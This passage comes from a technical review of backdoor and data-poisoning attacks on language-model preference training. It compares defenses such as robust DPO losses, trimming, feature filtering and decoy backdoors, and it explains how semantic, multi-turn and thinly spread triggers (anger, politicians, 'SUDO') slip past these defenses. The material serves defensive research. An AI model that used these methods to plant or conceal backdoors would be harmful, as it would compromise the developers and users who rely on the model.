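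A theoretical comparison favors DPO. Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, study an attacker who adds pairs to a clean dataset until the trained model matches a chosen target. For DPO, they show that the number of added pairs n must be at least roughly

n ≥ (λ/ξ)(D − δ)² − N

where D is the distance between the target's weights and the reference model's, δ is the error the attacker accepts, N is the number of clean pairs, and ξ is about 0.28. λ is the strength of an extra penalty on the squared distance from the reference weights. Comparing this minimum with an upper limit for RLHF, Nika and colleagues conclude that DPO becomes harder to poison relative to RLHF as the target moves further from the reference model.

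The bound has little bearing on the experiments above. With 42,500 clean pairs and λ = 1, D would have to exceed 109 before the formula required even one poisoned pair. Nika and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is empty when clean data are plentiful and the target is close. The standard DPO loss omits the extra penalty (λ = 0), which makes the bound empty at any distance. The proof also covers only log-linear models. The attacker in this theory has to change the whole model against the influence of the clean pairs, whereas a trigger lets an attacker avoid most of that influence.

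The attacker's access to the data could matter more than the choice between DPO and RLHF. Nearly all of these attacks change the prompts or answers as well as the labels. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) argues that the most realistic attacker is an annotator who can change only the labels. Such an annotator couldn't add "SUDO" to a prompt, so the trigger would have to be something users' prompts already contain, such as a topic or, as in *GREAT* (2025), an emotion.

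## Preference training that tolerates corrupted comparisons

Annotators mislabel some preference pairs even without an attack, so researchers have designed training methods that tolerate wrong labels. The best-known methods assume that errors are random and equally common on every kind of prompt. A backdoor attack breaks this assumption because its wrong labels are all on pairs that contain the trigger.

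### Two losses for random errors

Let ℓ be the DPO loss on a pair as labeled, and ℓ′ the loss on the same pair with its labels swapped. If each label is wrong with probability e, the developer can replace ℓ with either of two losses:

smoothed loss = (1 − e)ℓ + eℓ′

unbiased loss = [(1 − e)ℓ − eℓ′] / (1 − 2e)

Practitioners were already using the smoothed loss when Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, introduced the unbiased one.

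The smoothed loss limits the model's confidence but doesn't correct wrong labels. When all the labels agree, ordinary DPO keeps widening the margin between the two answers, while the smoothed loss is lowest when the model prefers the labeled answer with probability 1 − e. Suppose everyone would prefer the same answer, but 10% of the labels are wrong. Ordinary DPO trains the model toward preferring that answer with probability 90%. The smoothed loss with e = 0.1 trains it toward 82%, which is further from the true preference of 100%.

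The unbiased loss corrects the errors only on average. Averaging it over correct and flipped labels cancels the ℓ′ terms and leaves [(1 − e)² − e²]ℓ / (1 − 2e), which equals ℓ. The table shows this for a model that has learned the right preference with a margin of 2, again with 10% of labels wrong. Each number is the strength of the push toward the right answer, in multiples of β.

| Loss | Correct pair | Flipped pair | Average |
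|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 0.12 | −0.88 | 0.02 |
| Smoothed | 0.02 | −0.78 | −0.06 |
| Unbiased | 0.24 | −1.01 | 0.12 |

The unbiased loss pushes harder on every pair, including the flipped ones, which restores the average push of 0.12 that clean data would give. Training also needs more data, about 1/(1 − 2e)² times as much in the log-linear models that Chowdhury and colleagues analyze. That is 1.6 times as many pairs at e = 0.1 and 25 times as many at e = 0.4.

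In their main test, Chowdhury and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large to continue film reviews in a positive tone, using 10,000 preference pairs with 40% of the labels flipped at random. The average score from a sentiment classifier was 0.99 with the unbiased loss, the same as with clean data. Ordinary DPO scored 0.88 and the smoothed loss 0.83. Both corrections also work on a reward model's loss. After PPO, the scores were 0.94 with the unbiased loss, 0.87 with the smoothed loss and 0.78 with no correction.

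### Why a trigger defeats the correction

Suppose an attacker flips the labels on 1,000 of 100,000 preference pairs and adds the trigger to their prompts, while 20 clean pairs contain the trigger by chance. The overall error rate is 1%, but among prompts with the trigger it is 98%. The correction requires an error rate below 50%. Above that, most labels are wrong, so the labels alone favor the wrong response.

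With e = 0.01, ordinary DPO trains the model to prefer the harmful answer with 98% probability when the trigger is present. The smoothed loss lowers this target to 97%, but the unbiased loss raises it to 99%, which slightly strengthens the backdoor.

A much larger e doesn't solve the problem. Setting e = 0.3 in the smoothed loss lowers the target to 69%, but DPO measures preferences relative to the reference model. With β = 0.1, a 69% preference still means that training has multiplied the odds of the harmful answer against the refusal by about 3,300. Setting e this high also limits what the model learns from the clean pairs.

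Chowdhury and colleagues treat e as known in their theory and suggest choosing it by cross-validation in practice. Cross-validation on held-out pairs from the same dataset would give a value near 0.01 and no information about the trigger. A defender who knew the trigger could calculate the right value of e for prompts that contain it, but could also swap the labels back.

### Guarantees when an attacker chooses the labels

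Other theoretical work doesn't assume that label errors are random. In *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment*, Zhou, Wu and Orabona (2025) consider an attacker who can inspect the data and choose up to a fraction α of the labels. For linear reward models and log-linear policies, they derive an upper bound on how much reward the trained model can lose. The bound has one term that shrinks as the dataset grows and another, proportional to √α, that doesn't. When α is 1%, √α is 0.1.

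A stronger version replaces √α with α/ξ, where ξ measures how well the data cover the feature direction they cover least. With a trigger, this limit is too loose to rule anything out. If only 1% of pairs contain the trigger, ξ is at most about 0.01 for a feature that depends on the trigger, so α/ξ is at least 1.

Both versions also concern the average reward over ordinary prompts. A backdoor that activates only on a phrase ordinary users never write barely changes that average, so a model can satisfy the guarantee and still contain the backdoor.

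These results don't require the defender to know α, but they offer little defense. Without added privacy noise, the method that Zhou and colleagues analyze is ordinary logistic regression, so the theorem mainly describes how much damage corrupted labels can do. *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2024) presents a new training method for a stronger attacker, who can also change the answers themselves. When coverage is limited, its limit grows with the fourth root of the corrupted share, which is 0.32 when 1% of the data is corrupted. Zhou and colleagues report an error in the proof for good coverage, and the corrected limit is looser.

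Their analysis also shows that correcting for random errors can increase the effect of deliberate ones. Flipping a label changes the ordinary loss by ℓ′ − ℓ and the unbiased loss by (ℓ′ − ℓ)/(1 − 2e). With e = 0.3, each flip the attacker chooses changes the unbiased loss 2.5 times as much as the ordinary loss.

### Trimming the pairs that could do the most damage

Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, designed two defenses for flips that an attacker chooses. They rely on the researchers' earlier result that, in a log-linear model, flipping a pair shifts its gradient by a constant. The size of that shift is the pair's impact score:

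s = β‖ψ(x, y₊) − ψ(x, y₋)‖

Here ψ is the fixed list of features the model uses for a prompt and an answer. The score does not depend on which answer the label favors, so the defender can compute it before training without knowing which labels are wrong.

Trim-K removes the K pairs with the highest scores and runs DPO on the rest. Soft-Trim-K keeps every pair but weights the pair ranked r among the top K by exp(−(K + 1 − r)/τ). With K = 48,000 and τ = 20,000, the weight rises from 0.09 for the highest-scoring pair to almost 1 for the last of the K. Both methods limit the damage that any flip could cause, without trying to identify the flipped pairs.

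The guarantee holds for every possible set of up to K flips in a dataset of N pairs. If δ is the highest score left after trimming and S is the sum of the K removed scores, the gradient on the attacked data differs from that of ordinary DPO on clean data by at most

(Kδ + S)/N + Kδ/(N − K)

Part of the error comes from discarding clean information, and the rest comes from flipped comparisons that survive the trimming. If training stays within a bounded region, there is also a limit on how far the final model can move from the clean one.

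However, the formula doesn't show that trimming helps. With no defense, K flips can shift the average gradient by at most S/N, which is never larger than the limit for Trim-K. The actual error from trimming may be much smaller than its limit, so experiments are needed to show whether the method helps.

Yang and colleagues tested a log-linear model that ranks Reddit replies using 384 fixed text features. They flipped 30% of 160,000 training pairs in three ways: at random, by picking those with the highest impact scores, and by picking those that together steered the model toward a particular wrong policy. The table shows the KL divergence from a model trained by ordinary DPO on clean data, so lower is better. The penalty discourages large changes from the reference model's weights. WDPO is designed to handle differences between the annotators in the training data and the eventual users.

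| Method | No attack | Random | Highest impact | Targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 0 | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| DPO with penalty | 0.069 | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trim-K | 0 | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Trim-K with penalty | 0.069 | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| Soft-Trim-K | 0 | 0.037 | 0.064 | 0.320 |
| Soft-Trim-K with penalty | 0.069 | 0.089 | 0.093 | 0.123 |
| Unbiased loss | 0 | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
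| WDPO | 0.096 | 0.098 | 0.101 | 0.103 |

Trim-K worked best when the attacker flipped exactly the pairs it removes. Against the targeted attack, it removed only 42% of the flipped pairs and did worse than no defense. Adding the penalty helped, but the penalty alone produced most of that improvement, and WDPO did even better. The unbiased loss was the best method against random flips but the worst against targeted ones.

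The defender has to supply K, and the guarantee holds only if K is at least the true number of flips. Setting K too high discards clean data. When the data were clean but K was still 48,000, the divergence was 0.018 for Trim-K and 0.007 for Soft-Trim-K. The zeros in the table are for a defender who knows there is no attack.

The defenses also did poorly against small attacks, which matter most for backdoors. With 5% of the labels flipped in three smaller datasets, Trim-K with the penalty ended two to three times as far from the clean model as undefended DPO did. Without the penalty, it did no better than undefended DPO.

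Yang and colleagues didn't test an attack with a trigger. The impact score measures how much the two answers differ, so it may have little to do with whether the prompt contains a trigger. In that case, if an attacker poisoned 1,000 random pairs out of 100,000, trimming the 1,000 highest-scoring pairs would remove only about ten of the poisoned ones. The method is also harder to apply to a full language model, because the effect of a flip changes during training. The only nonlinear test used a network with eight hidden units. Adding Trim-K to the penalty reduced the divergence from 0.141 to 0.115, and recomputing the scores every 500 steps reduced it to 0.106.

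### Learning a bias in order to discount it

In Afzali, Afsharrad and colleagues (2025), in *One Goal, Many Challenges*, the developer plants backdoors on purpose to deal with known biases, such as a preference for long answers. The method, CNRPO, requires a small auxiliary dataset for each bias, in which many of the preferences reflect that bias. It has two stages:

1. Add a different marker to the prompts in each auxiliary dataset and train with DPO, so that each marker makes the model show one bias.
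2. Train on the main dataset without the markers, using the biased version of the model to discount pairs that the bias already explains.

For one bias with marker t, the loss in the second stage is

−log σ(γh(x) − βh_ref(x) + αh(x + t))

where h(x) = log [π(y₊ | x) / π(y₋ | x)] measures how strongly the model favors the labeled answer, and h_ref measures the same for the reference model. The settings γ, β and α weight the three terms. Training treats the last term as a constant.

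This works much like the weak partner in a product of experts. Suppose α is 0.45 and the first two terms cancel. Without the last term, the push toward the labeled answer is 0.5γ. With it, the push falls to about 0.10γ if the biased version favors that answer with h = 5, and rises to about 0.90γ if the biased version favors the other answer equally strongly.

Afzali and colleagues tested CNRPO on Llama-2-7B with preferences that rewarded harmful answers. A reward model trained on clean data scored the results for harmfulness, where lower is better.

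| Share of biased pairs | Ordinary DPO | Smoothed loss | Unbiased loss | CNRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.51 | 3.76 | 3.38 | 2.54 |
| 10% | 3.64 | 3.21 | 3.60 | 2.72 |
| 15% | 3.67 | 3.28 | 3.96 | 2.94 |

The results for length bias are less clear. With 30% biased pairs, CNRPO's answers averaged 363 tokens, compared with 450 for the unbiased loss. But GPT-4 chose CNRPO's answers over those of the original fine-tuned model only 49% of the time, compared with 57% for the unbiased loss. GPT-4's judgments may be biased toward longer answers, which would explain part of this gap.

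Afzali and colleagues didn't test CNRPO against a hidden trigger. It might weaken one, because a version of the model that favors harmful answers on every prompt would also favor them when the attacker's trigger is present. The defender would need to guess the attacker's goal and collect examples of it, but wouldn't need to know the trigger. The extra term reduces the poisoned pairs' influence without eliminating it, so long training could still teach the backdoor. The procedure also has no step for removing the developer's own markers, which could still work in the finished model.

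### Filtering pairs by a reward model's features

Pathmanathan and colleagues found that filters that rank preference pairs by loss miss many of the poisoned pairs. Shi and colleagues used a method called SAFER to choose pairs to poison, but it can also be used to find pairs to delete. SAFER uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a model's internal representation as a combination of a few features from a large set, in this case 64 at a time out of 16,384.

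Shi and colleagues looked for features whose activity differed greatly between preferred and rejected answers. They asked GPT-4o to rate how relevant each feature was to safety and kept 32. A pair gets a high score if its preferred answer activates the safe features more, and the unsafe ones less, than its rejected answer. The filter deletes the pairs with the lowest scores, and the developer trains a new reward model on the rest.

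Deleting 4% of the pairs raised safety accuracy from 92.3% to 94.2% for a reward model with 1 billion parameters, and from 94.9% to 96.5% for one with 3 billion. Deleting 10% gave smaller gains. Shi and colleagues suggest that heavier filtering removes rare borderline cases that the model needs.

These data contained no planted poison, so the gains come from removing ordinary errors or disagreements. A flipped pair in which a harmful answer is ranked above a refusal should get a low score whether or not it contains a trigger, which makes this filter a plausible defense against the attack by Rando and Tramèr. It would be much less useful against an attack that promotes a brand, because the safety features don't measure brand promotion.

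*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) tests a defense on a reward model with a backdoor trigger that reverses its preferences. The model had been trained on preference pairs of which 10% were poisoned. The method runs the trained model on inputs with and without the trigger, finds the sparse features that the trigger activates most, and suppresses them. On Anthropic's harmlessness data, it corrected 95% of the reversed preferences, but 4% of the preferences that had been right without the trigger became wrong. Suppressing directions in the model's ordinary representations corrected less than 1% of the reversed preferences.

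A second version learns a correction to the reward from the same features. It corrected 92% of reversed preferences on factual questions but only 21% on the harmlessness data.

Both versions need examples with the trigger, and a defender who has those could instead search the training data for the trigger and delete the poisoned pairs. The repair is therefore most useful for a reward model that someone else trained and whose trigger is now known. The experiments test only the reward model, so they don't show whether a language model trained with the repaired version would avoid the backdoor.

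### When annotators honestly disagree

All of these methods can treat a real difference of opinion as an error. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer one answer and 40% prefer the other, and nobody has made a mistake. The unbiased loss with e = 0.3 trains the model as if (0.6 − 0.3)/(1 − 2 × 0.3) = 75% preferred the first. If the true split is 75–25, the formula gives 112.5%, which no model can match, so training keeps widening the margin. The smoothed loss with the same e shrinks the margin instead, turning a 60–40 split into 54–46.

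Trim-K removes the pairs whose answers differ most, regardless of disagreement, and these may include the clearest comparisons. CNRPO discounts whatever the developer has called a bias, such as a preference for long answers, even though some annotators may want the detail. SAFER tends to delete pairs in which an annotator preferred a full answer to a refusal, including cases where the refusal was overcautious.

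Disagreement is also seldom random. Yang and colleagues list systematic differences between annotators as an ordinary source of noise in preference data. If a small group of annotators consistently prefers different answers on one subject, its labels form the same pattern as poisoned labels that use that subject as the trigger.

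## Triggers defined by meaning

A semantic trigger is a topic, stance or emotion that people can express in many different ways. A fixed phrase is a surface pattern even if it reads as natural English, though some researchers call any natural-sounding trigger semantic. A developer could find a fixed phrase by counting repeated strings, but this wouldn't work for a trigger such as anger, because angry messages have no string in common.

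### Natural phrases with fixed wording

Kim and Lee, who defend models by planting and removing decoy backdoors, also tested their method on what they call a semantic trigger. They put "As my personal assistant," in front of each prompt they poisoned, such as a question about the area of a rectangle. The table shows the results for Llama2-7B.

| Backdoor behavior | ASR, no defense | ASR, MB-Defense | Clean accuracy, no defense | Clean accuracy, MB-Defense |
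|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rudeness | 83.5% | 0.0% | 44.5% | 56.4% |
| Refusal | 89.4% | 1.4% | 49.5% | 56.9% |

The defense removed almost all of both backdoors and brought accuracy close to 57.8%, the accuracy of a model trained on clean data. This is evidence that it can work against a trigger that looks nothing like its decoys, which are short strings such as "mn".

The phrase has the same words in the same place every time, so a model can detect it without understanding it, just as it can detect the inserted sentence in the main experiments. The result is therefore not evidence about triggers defined by meaning. Kim and Lee also didn't try any other defense on this phrase, so it is hard to say whether the backdoor was difficult to remove.

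A model can learn to ignore a trigger phrase such as "As my personal assistant," because deleting it leaves the question about the rectangle unchanged. MB-Defense trains the model to do this by pairing clean prompts with copies that contain a decoy. When the trigger is a topic, such as a politician, the question has no such clean copy, because the model can't ignore the politician and still answer. Kim and Lee list more varied and meaningful triggers as future work.

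### Topics compared with fixed words

In *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models*, Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues (2026) compared two kinds of trigger, topics and fixed words, for slanted answers about abortion, Joe Biden and OpenAI. They call the fixed words "syntactic" triggers, although these don't involve sentence structure. They assumed that the attacker builds and distributes the model, so they could use poisoning rates of 5%, 33%, 50% and 100%. Someone who only contributes data could rarely reach even 5%.

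Three of the attacks used the topic as the trigger. In one, Virtual Prompt Injection, GPT-4 wrote the slanted answers. The other two trained the model on slanted answers written by Llama 2, one with ordinary fine-tuning and the other with DPO. The table shows GPT-5-nano's ratings of how negative the final models' answers were, on a scale from 0 to 1. Each figure is an average over the three topics and four poisoning rates. The unpoisoned Llama-2-7B chat model scored 0.13 for negativity and 46% on MMLU.

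| Attack | Trigger | Negativity, no defense | After CROW | After CleanGen | MMLU after CROW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual Prompt Injection | Topic | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.14 | 40% |
| Fine-tuning on Llama 2's answers | Topic | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 32% |
| DPO on Llama 2's answers | Topic | 0.29 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 29% |
| Composite attack | Words in several parts of the prompt | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 40% |
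| EmbedX | Words with altered embeddings | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.13 | 38% |

Das and colleagues conclude that semantic triggers are generally better at making answers negative, but the source of the answers may explain much of the difference. Ordinary fine-tuning on Llama 2's own answers did no better than the fixed words. At poisoning rates up to 50% it hardly changed the model, with scores between 0.11 and 0.17. Scores rose to between 0.24 and 0.58 only when all the training data was poisoned. With no clean examples, the model could have become negative about everything instead of learning a trigger. Das and colleagues measured its general knowledge but not its tone on other subjects.

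Neither of the two defenses acts during training. CROW fine-tunes the finished model so that its internal representations change more consistently from layer to layer. It failed against Virtual Prompt Injection but worked against the other topic attacks, even strong ones. With 100% poison about OpenAI, CROW lowered the score from 0.58 to 0.10 for ordinary fine-tuning but raised it from 0.49 to 0.58 for Virtual Prompt Injection. A topic trigger alone is therefore not enough to defeat CROW. The defense also considerably damaged the models' general knowledge.

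CleanGen, which replaces suspicious tokens as the model writes, brought the score under every attack close to normal without lowering MMLU accuracy. It used the original chat model as its reference, which a developer who fine-tunes on untrusted data would also have. But the fine-tuning in these tests taught the model little besides the backdoor. In a real project, CleanGen might also replace the new behavior the developer wanted, since the original model would give that behavior a low probability too.

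### Anger as a trigger

The emotion attack in *GREAT* is a better test of triggers defined by meaning. Its backdoor makes a model comply with violent requests when the user sounds angry. The poisoned preference pairs combine such requests with angry text and mark the harmful answer as preferred. The test messages used angry wording that was not in the training data, and some were about new subjects.

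The table shows how often Llama-3.1-8B complied with angry violent requests after DPO. For comparison, it includes a model whose poisoned pairs contained the word "SUDO" instead of angry text.

| Poisoning rate | "SUDO" backdoor, new wording | Anger backdoor, new wording | Anger backdoor, new subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 47.8% | 71.7% | 71.8% |
| 10% | 51.2% | 85.6% | 86.9% |

The model with the "SUDO" backdoor had no training that linked anger to compliance, yet it complied about half the time. The anger in the poisoned data therefore accounts for roughly 24 points of the success rate at 1% poison and 34 points at 10%. These figures are only estimates, because the "SUDO" model also learned from flipped labels and may refuse less often than a clean model. Still, the backdoor clearly spread to angry messages the model had never seen. The attack also worked with fear instead of anger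 and, slightly less well, with PPO instead of DPO.

Six existing defenses did little to stop the attack. On Llama-3.2-1B with 10% poison, it succeeded on 75.8% of requests with new angry wording without a defense. Five of the defenses reduced this only to between 70% and 75%, including ONION, which deletes odd words, two methods that search internal representations for unusual examples, and CleanGen. Merging the model's weights with those of other models worked best, reducing it to 53%. None of the six changes how a model learns from its training examples, so the results give little evidence about how well honeypots, weak partner models or decoys would work.

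CleanGen's failure here is surprising because it worked against slanted answers. One possible reason is that the reference model also tends to comply with violent requests, so CleanGen replaces little of the output.

The researchers also asked GPT-5.2 to look for the poison. It found more poison, with fewer false alarms, when told that the triggers were emotional, and did better still when told how the triggers were written. A developer with no specific suspicion couldn't give those hints.

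### What the defenses assume about triggers

Honeypots and weak partner models work only if a shallow network can recognize the trigger. It may be able to recognize some topics. A question about Joe Biden will usually contain his name, which is as easy to detect in the lower layers as a rare token, even though Yan and colleagues made sure that their test questions differed in wording from the poisoned ones. Anger can appear in a sarcastic message with no angry words, so recognizing it probably takes higher layers, and Tang and colleagues found that a honeypot attached there begins to learn the task too. Their results were already weaker for style and syntax triggers than for word triggers.

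Early stopping and anti-backdoor learning work only if the model learns the trigger and the task at different times. Pretraining has already taught a language model to recognize politicians and anger, so fine-tuning only has to connect a new response to something the model can already detect. The model could therefore learn a semantic backdoor about as quickly as the task, leaving no good time to stop training. Slanted answers about Biden took few examples to teach, which fits this idea but is weak evidence for it, because it doesn't show when during training the model learned the slant.

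No published experiment appears to have tested either prediction directly, by training a honeypot on an emotion trigger or by tracking a topic backdoor through a training run.

Researchers have done more to test whether poisoned examples look odd. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is to a language model. In *GREAT*, adding "SUDO" raised the perplexity of prompts by 59%, but adding angry text raised it by only 2.7%. The answers can look normal too. Das and colleagues found that their negative training answers had a perplexity of 5.4 to 6.0 under an unpoisoned Llama 2, compared with 6.1 to 7.5 for the positive ones. A filter that removed improbable answers would therefore tend to remove the positively slanted ones first. Filtering answers about Biden by ChatGPT's quality ratings instead removed nearly all of the negative poison, but it removed the positive poison at about the same rate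 as clean data.

### Poison or honest opinion

Suppose 260 of the 52,000 examples in a dataset answer questions about one politician, and all 260 answers are negative. An attacker may have written them, or contributors who dislike the politician may have. If the text is the same in both cases, a training method that uses only the data can't remove the slant in one case and keep it in the other.

In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) make a similar argument about image classifiers, that a defender can't distinguish a trigger from an ordinary feature of the data without some assumption about the clean data or the attack. They support this with examples, not a formal proof. In one experiment, they pasted hats onto ImageNet pictures of cats and kept the correct labels. After training, adding a hat to a picture of something else pushed the classifier toward "cat".

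A model can also have a trigger that nobody planted. Adding a tennis ball to a picture can make an ordinary ImageNet classifier output "tennis ball", because of the training images for that class. An attacker could exploit this without changing the training data.

The same ambiguity exists in language models. Yan and colleagues' unpoisoned Alpaca model gave negative answers about Joe Biden 0% of the time, Donald Trump 35.5%, capital punishment 33% and censorship 52.2%. Their model poisoned against Biden gave negative answers about Biden 44.5% of the time and about Trump 36%. Someone who saw only those last two figures couldn't tell that an attacker had caused the first and ordinary data the second.

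Khaddaj and colleagues show that existing defenses rely on assumptions that attackers can violate. Clustering assumes that poisoned examples have distinct internal representations, which an adaptive attack can prevent. Other methods assume that the trigger is small, which is false when the trigger is a hat, or that training on poisoned examples doesn't help the model with clean ones, which can be false for clean-label poison. Some defenses with formal guarantees assume that features shared by many examples are enough to do the task well. But real datasets also contain rare features that matter, so to stay accurate, these defenses can guarantee protection against only a small number of poisoned examples.

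### Assuming that the trigger is the strongest feature

Khaddaj and colleagues propose a different assumption, which they link to the success of the attack. Take a feature such as a red square in the corner of an image. Let g(k) be how strongly models favor the given label on images with that feature when k other such images are in their training data. The strength of the feature is

s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

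or how much one more example helps. In a successful attack, g is low with no poison and high with all of it, so it must rise steeply somewhere in between. The defense assumes that the trigger is stronger than any other feature that appears in the same number of examples.

They estimated these strengths by training 100,000 small networks for each experiment, usually on random halves of CIFAR-10. They then deleted the 10% of images (20% in one experiment) most closely linked to strong features. In eight attacks, accuracy on images with the trigger rose from 11–76% to 83–85%. Accuracy on clean images fell by 1.6 to 3.3 points.

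The assumption failed for one attack that poisoned 5% of the images. Half of the poisoned images were enough to teach the backdoor fully, so adding one more made no difference and the trigger's measured strength was close to zero. The method worked when the networks were trained on 30% of the data instead. A defender who doesn't know how much of the data is poisoned would have to try several subset sizes.

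Training 100,000 language models is not feasible, and the assumption also fits language data less well. A slant can be a weak feature, as in tests by Yan and colleagues where 520 poisoned examples raised the share of negative answers about abortion by only 22 points. Legitimate features can also be strong, as when a few examples teach a model a new format. Khaddaj and colleagues argue that any feature stronger than the trigger would itself make a better trigger, so there is no reason to prefer the attacker's. But a developer who wants the model to learn the new format would have a reason to treat the two differently.

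### Trusted references and balanced data

Another option is to compare the fine-tuned model with a model the developer trusts, such as the base model or one trained on trusted data. In the Biden attack, the share of negative answers about Biden rose from 0% to 44.5%, but the share rose by only 1.5 points for Kamala Harris and half a point for Trump. Such an isolated jump would be a good reason to inspect the training examples about Biden.

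The comparison can show that answers changed, but not whether the change is legitimate. New data about a real scandal could make answers about one politician more negative, just as poisoning can. The developer also has to think of testing the right topic. Any slant in the reference model counts as normal, so if the unpoisoned Alpaca model were the reference, 35.5% negative answers about Trump would be the standard. A small trusted dataset will also rarely mention the attacker's topic.

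The developer can also add balanced examples on the same topic. When the trigger is a topic such as Biden rather than a rare token, clean examples about that topic also contain the trigger, so they can counteract the poison. Yan and colleagues tested this with about 260 poisoned examples. The last column gives a simple prediction that the 44.5% falls in proportion to the poisoned share of the examples about Biden.

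| Clean examples about Biden added | Negative answers, measured | Negative answers, predicted |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44.5% | 44.5% |
| 130 | 29.0% | 29.7% |
| 260 | 21.5% | 22.3% |
| 390 | 14.5% | 17.8% |
| 520 | 13.0% | 14.8% |

The prediction fits quite well, which suggests that the model roughly averages its training examples about the topic. If the same rule held for larger numbers of clean examples, reducing negative answers to 1% would take about 11,000 of them, or more than 40 for each poisoned one. The true number could be lower, since the last two measurements are below the prediction.

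Yan and colleagues point out that extra data makes training more expensive and that no developer could cover every controversial topic. Telling the finished model to avoid bias is cheaper, but it had almost no effect on Alpaca. On a poisoned GPT-3.5 Turbo, it reduced negative answers about Biden from 29% to 12%, compared with 0.5% for a clean model.

A developer who uses balanced data doesn't need to know who wrote the negative examples or why. But balanced data weakens honest criticism as much as planted criticism, so the developer has to decide what tone the model should take on each topic.

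## Triggers and poison spread across many examples

Most defenses look for a single trigger or judge training examples one at a time. An attacker can split a trigger into parts that do nothing alone, or spread the poison thinly over thousands of examples that each look normal. Poison can also work only in combination with clean data, so that it has no visible effect until a developer mixes them.

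### Triggers whose parts must all appear

In a chat, the parts of a trigger can sit in different messages. Hao, Yang and Lin (2024) used two topics as the parts in *Exploring Backdoor Vulnerabilities of Chat Models*. In one setup, the model refused a harmful question about either robbery or drugs alone, but answered the second question if both topics came up in the same conversation. The attack succeeded more than 90% of the time on Vicuna-7B, an open chat model, and more than 60% of the time after further safety training.

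In *Securing Multi-turn Conversational Language Models From Distributed Backdoor Triggers*, Tong, Xu and colleagues (2024) put one trigger word in each of the user's first two messages. The backdoor made the model refuse harmless requests. They also added conversations with only one of the two words and a normal answer, so that the model learned to refuse only when both words appeared. The table shows how often Mistral-7B refused with 5% poison.

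| Trigger words | Both words | First only | Second only | Both, with ONION | Both, with BKI | Both, with contrastive decoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare tokens | 99.1% | 3.0% | 0.9% | 1.7% | 99.0% | 14.4% |
| Names | 97.6% | 11.0% | 0.8% | 54.6% | 98.6% | 12.5% |
| Optimized strings | 93.9% | 0.0% | 0.9% | 11.8% | 93.9% | 0.4% |

The order of the two words mattered little for names and optimized strings. Llama-3-8B learned the combination less precisely. With rare tokens and 5% poison, either word alone caused refusals 38% of the time, and the model also refused 36% of ordinary prompts, a rate that a developer would notice.

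ONION works well against Mistral's rare tokens but often misses names, which don't look odd. BKI deletes the words that most affect the model's internal state. Tong and colleagues say it fails because neither word has much effect without the other. This makes sense if BKI examines each message separately. If it examined whole conversations, both words should get high scores, because deleting either would switch the backdoor off. Tong and colleagues used ONION and BKI only on test inputs, because cleaning the training data would have taken about six times as long as fine-tuning.

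Their own defense, contrastive decoding, also acts after training. During generation, it subtracts an intermediate layer's log-probabilities from the final layer's, so tokens that the intermediate layer already favors become less likely. This can suppress the attacker's response only if the intermediate layer has already begun to predict it. The correction fades as the answer continues, to limit damage to ordinary text, so it might miss a backdoor that appears late in an answer. These tests didn't include that case.

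A filter that counts individual words can also miss a trigger that combines two words. Suppose 1,000 conversations contain both trigger words and a malicious answer, 1,000 contain only the first word and a normal answer, and 1,000 contain only the second word and a normal answer. Each word then appears in 2,000 conversations, half of them normal, so neither word reliably indicates a malicious answer. The pair always appears with a malicious answer, but a vocabulary of 10,000 words has about 50 million pairs to check.

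A defender can plant and remove a decoy backdoor without finding the original trigger. Iwahana and colleagues tested this defense against a trigger made of "2024" and a random string. The attack success rate fell from 66% to 0% on Llama-3.1-8B, from 49% to 1% on Qwen2.5-7B and from 32% to 0% on Mistral-7B. The result is encouraging, but the attack was fairly weak, and both parts of the trigger were in the same prompt. The researchers also didn't report a rate for either part alone. The random string was the whole trigger in the main tests, so the model may have learned to react to it without the number.

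### Cues too faint to find one example at a time

A filter that scores each example separately becomes less effective when the poison differs only slightly from clean data. Suppose suspicion scores average 0 for clean examples and 0.2 for poisoned ones, both with a standard deviation of 1. A cutoff at 0.2 would catch half of the poison but also delete 42% of the clean data.

Averaging the scores helps if the developer knows which examples belong together. For 1,000 examples from one contributor, the average has a standard error of about 0.03, so an average of 0.2 would stand out. But if the same 1,000 examples are mixed with 99,000 clean ones, with no record of who wrote them, they raise the overall average by only 0.002, which is less than its standard error.

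Examples can reinforce each other during training even if nothing identifies them as a group. If 1,000 examples each push the weights slightly in the same direction, their combined push is 1,000 times the size of one. If the 1,000 pushes are unrelated, they partly cancel and typically add up to only about 32 times the size of one.

*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) tests a filter that had far more help than a real developer could give it. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model to sort examples into five classes: clean data and poison about Catholicism, Reagan, Stalin or the UK. Even with 12,000 labeled training examples per class, it sorted only 40% of test examples correctly, compared with 20% for guessing. When they used it to filter a separate pool of poison, between 4,266 and 11,965 poisoned examples on each subject got through. An attack this faint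 presumably needs many examples, but with thousands still in the data, the filter offers little protection.

### Poison that works only when mixed with clean data

Adding clean data usually weakens poison or makes no difference. Clarke and colleagues call the opposite case, where clean data strengthens the poison, homeopathic learning.

Their main experiment builds on subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's output even though the trait isn't visible in that output. They told Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. Without that instruction, the same model continued lists for users with other names or no name. A format check ensured that the answers contained only numbers. They then fine-tuned fresh copies of Qwen3-8B on these lists and asked the copies ordinary questions.

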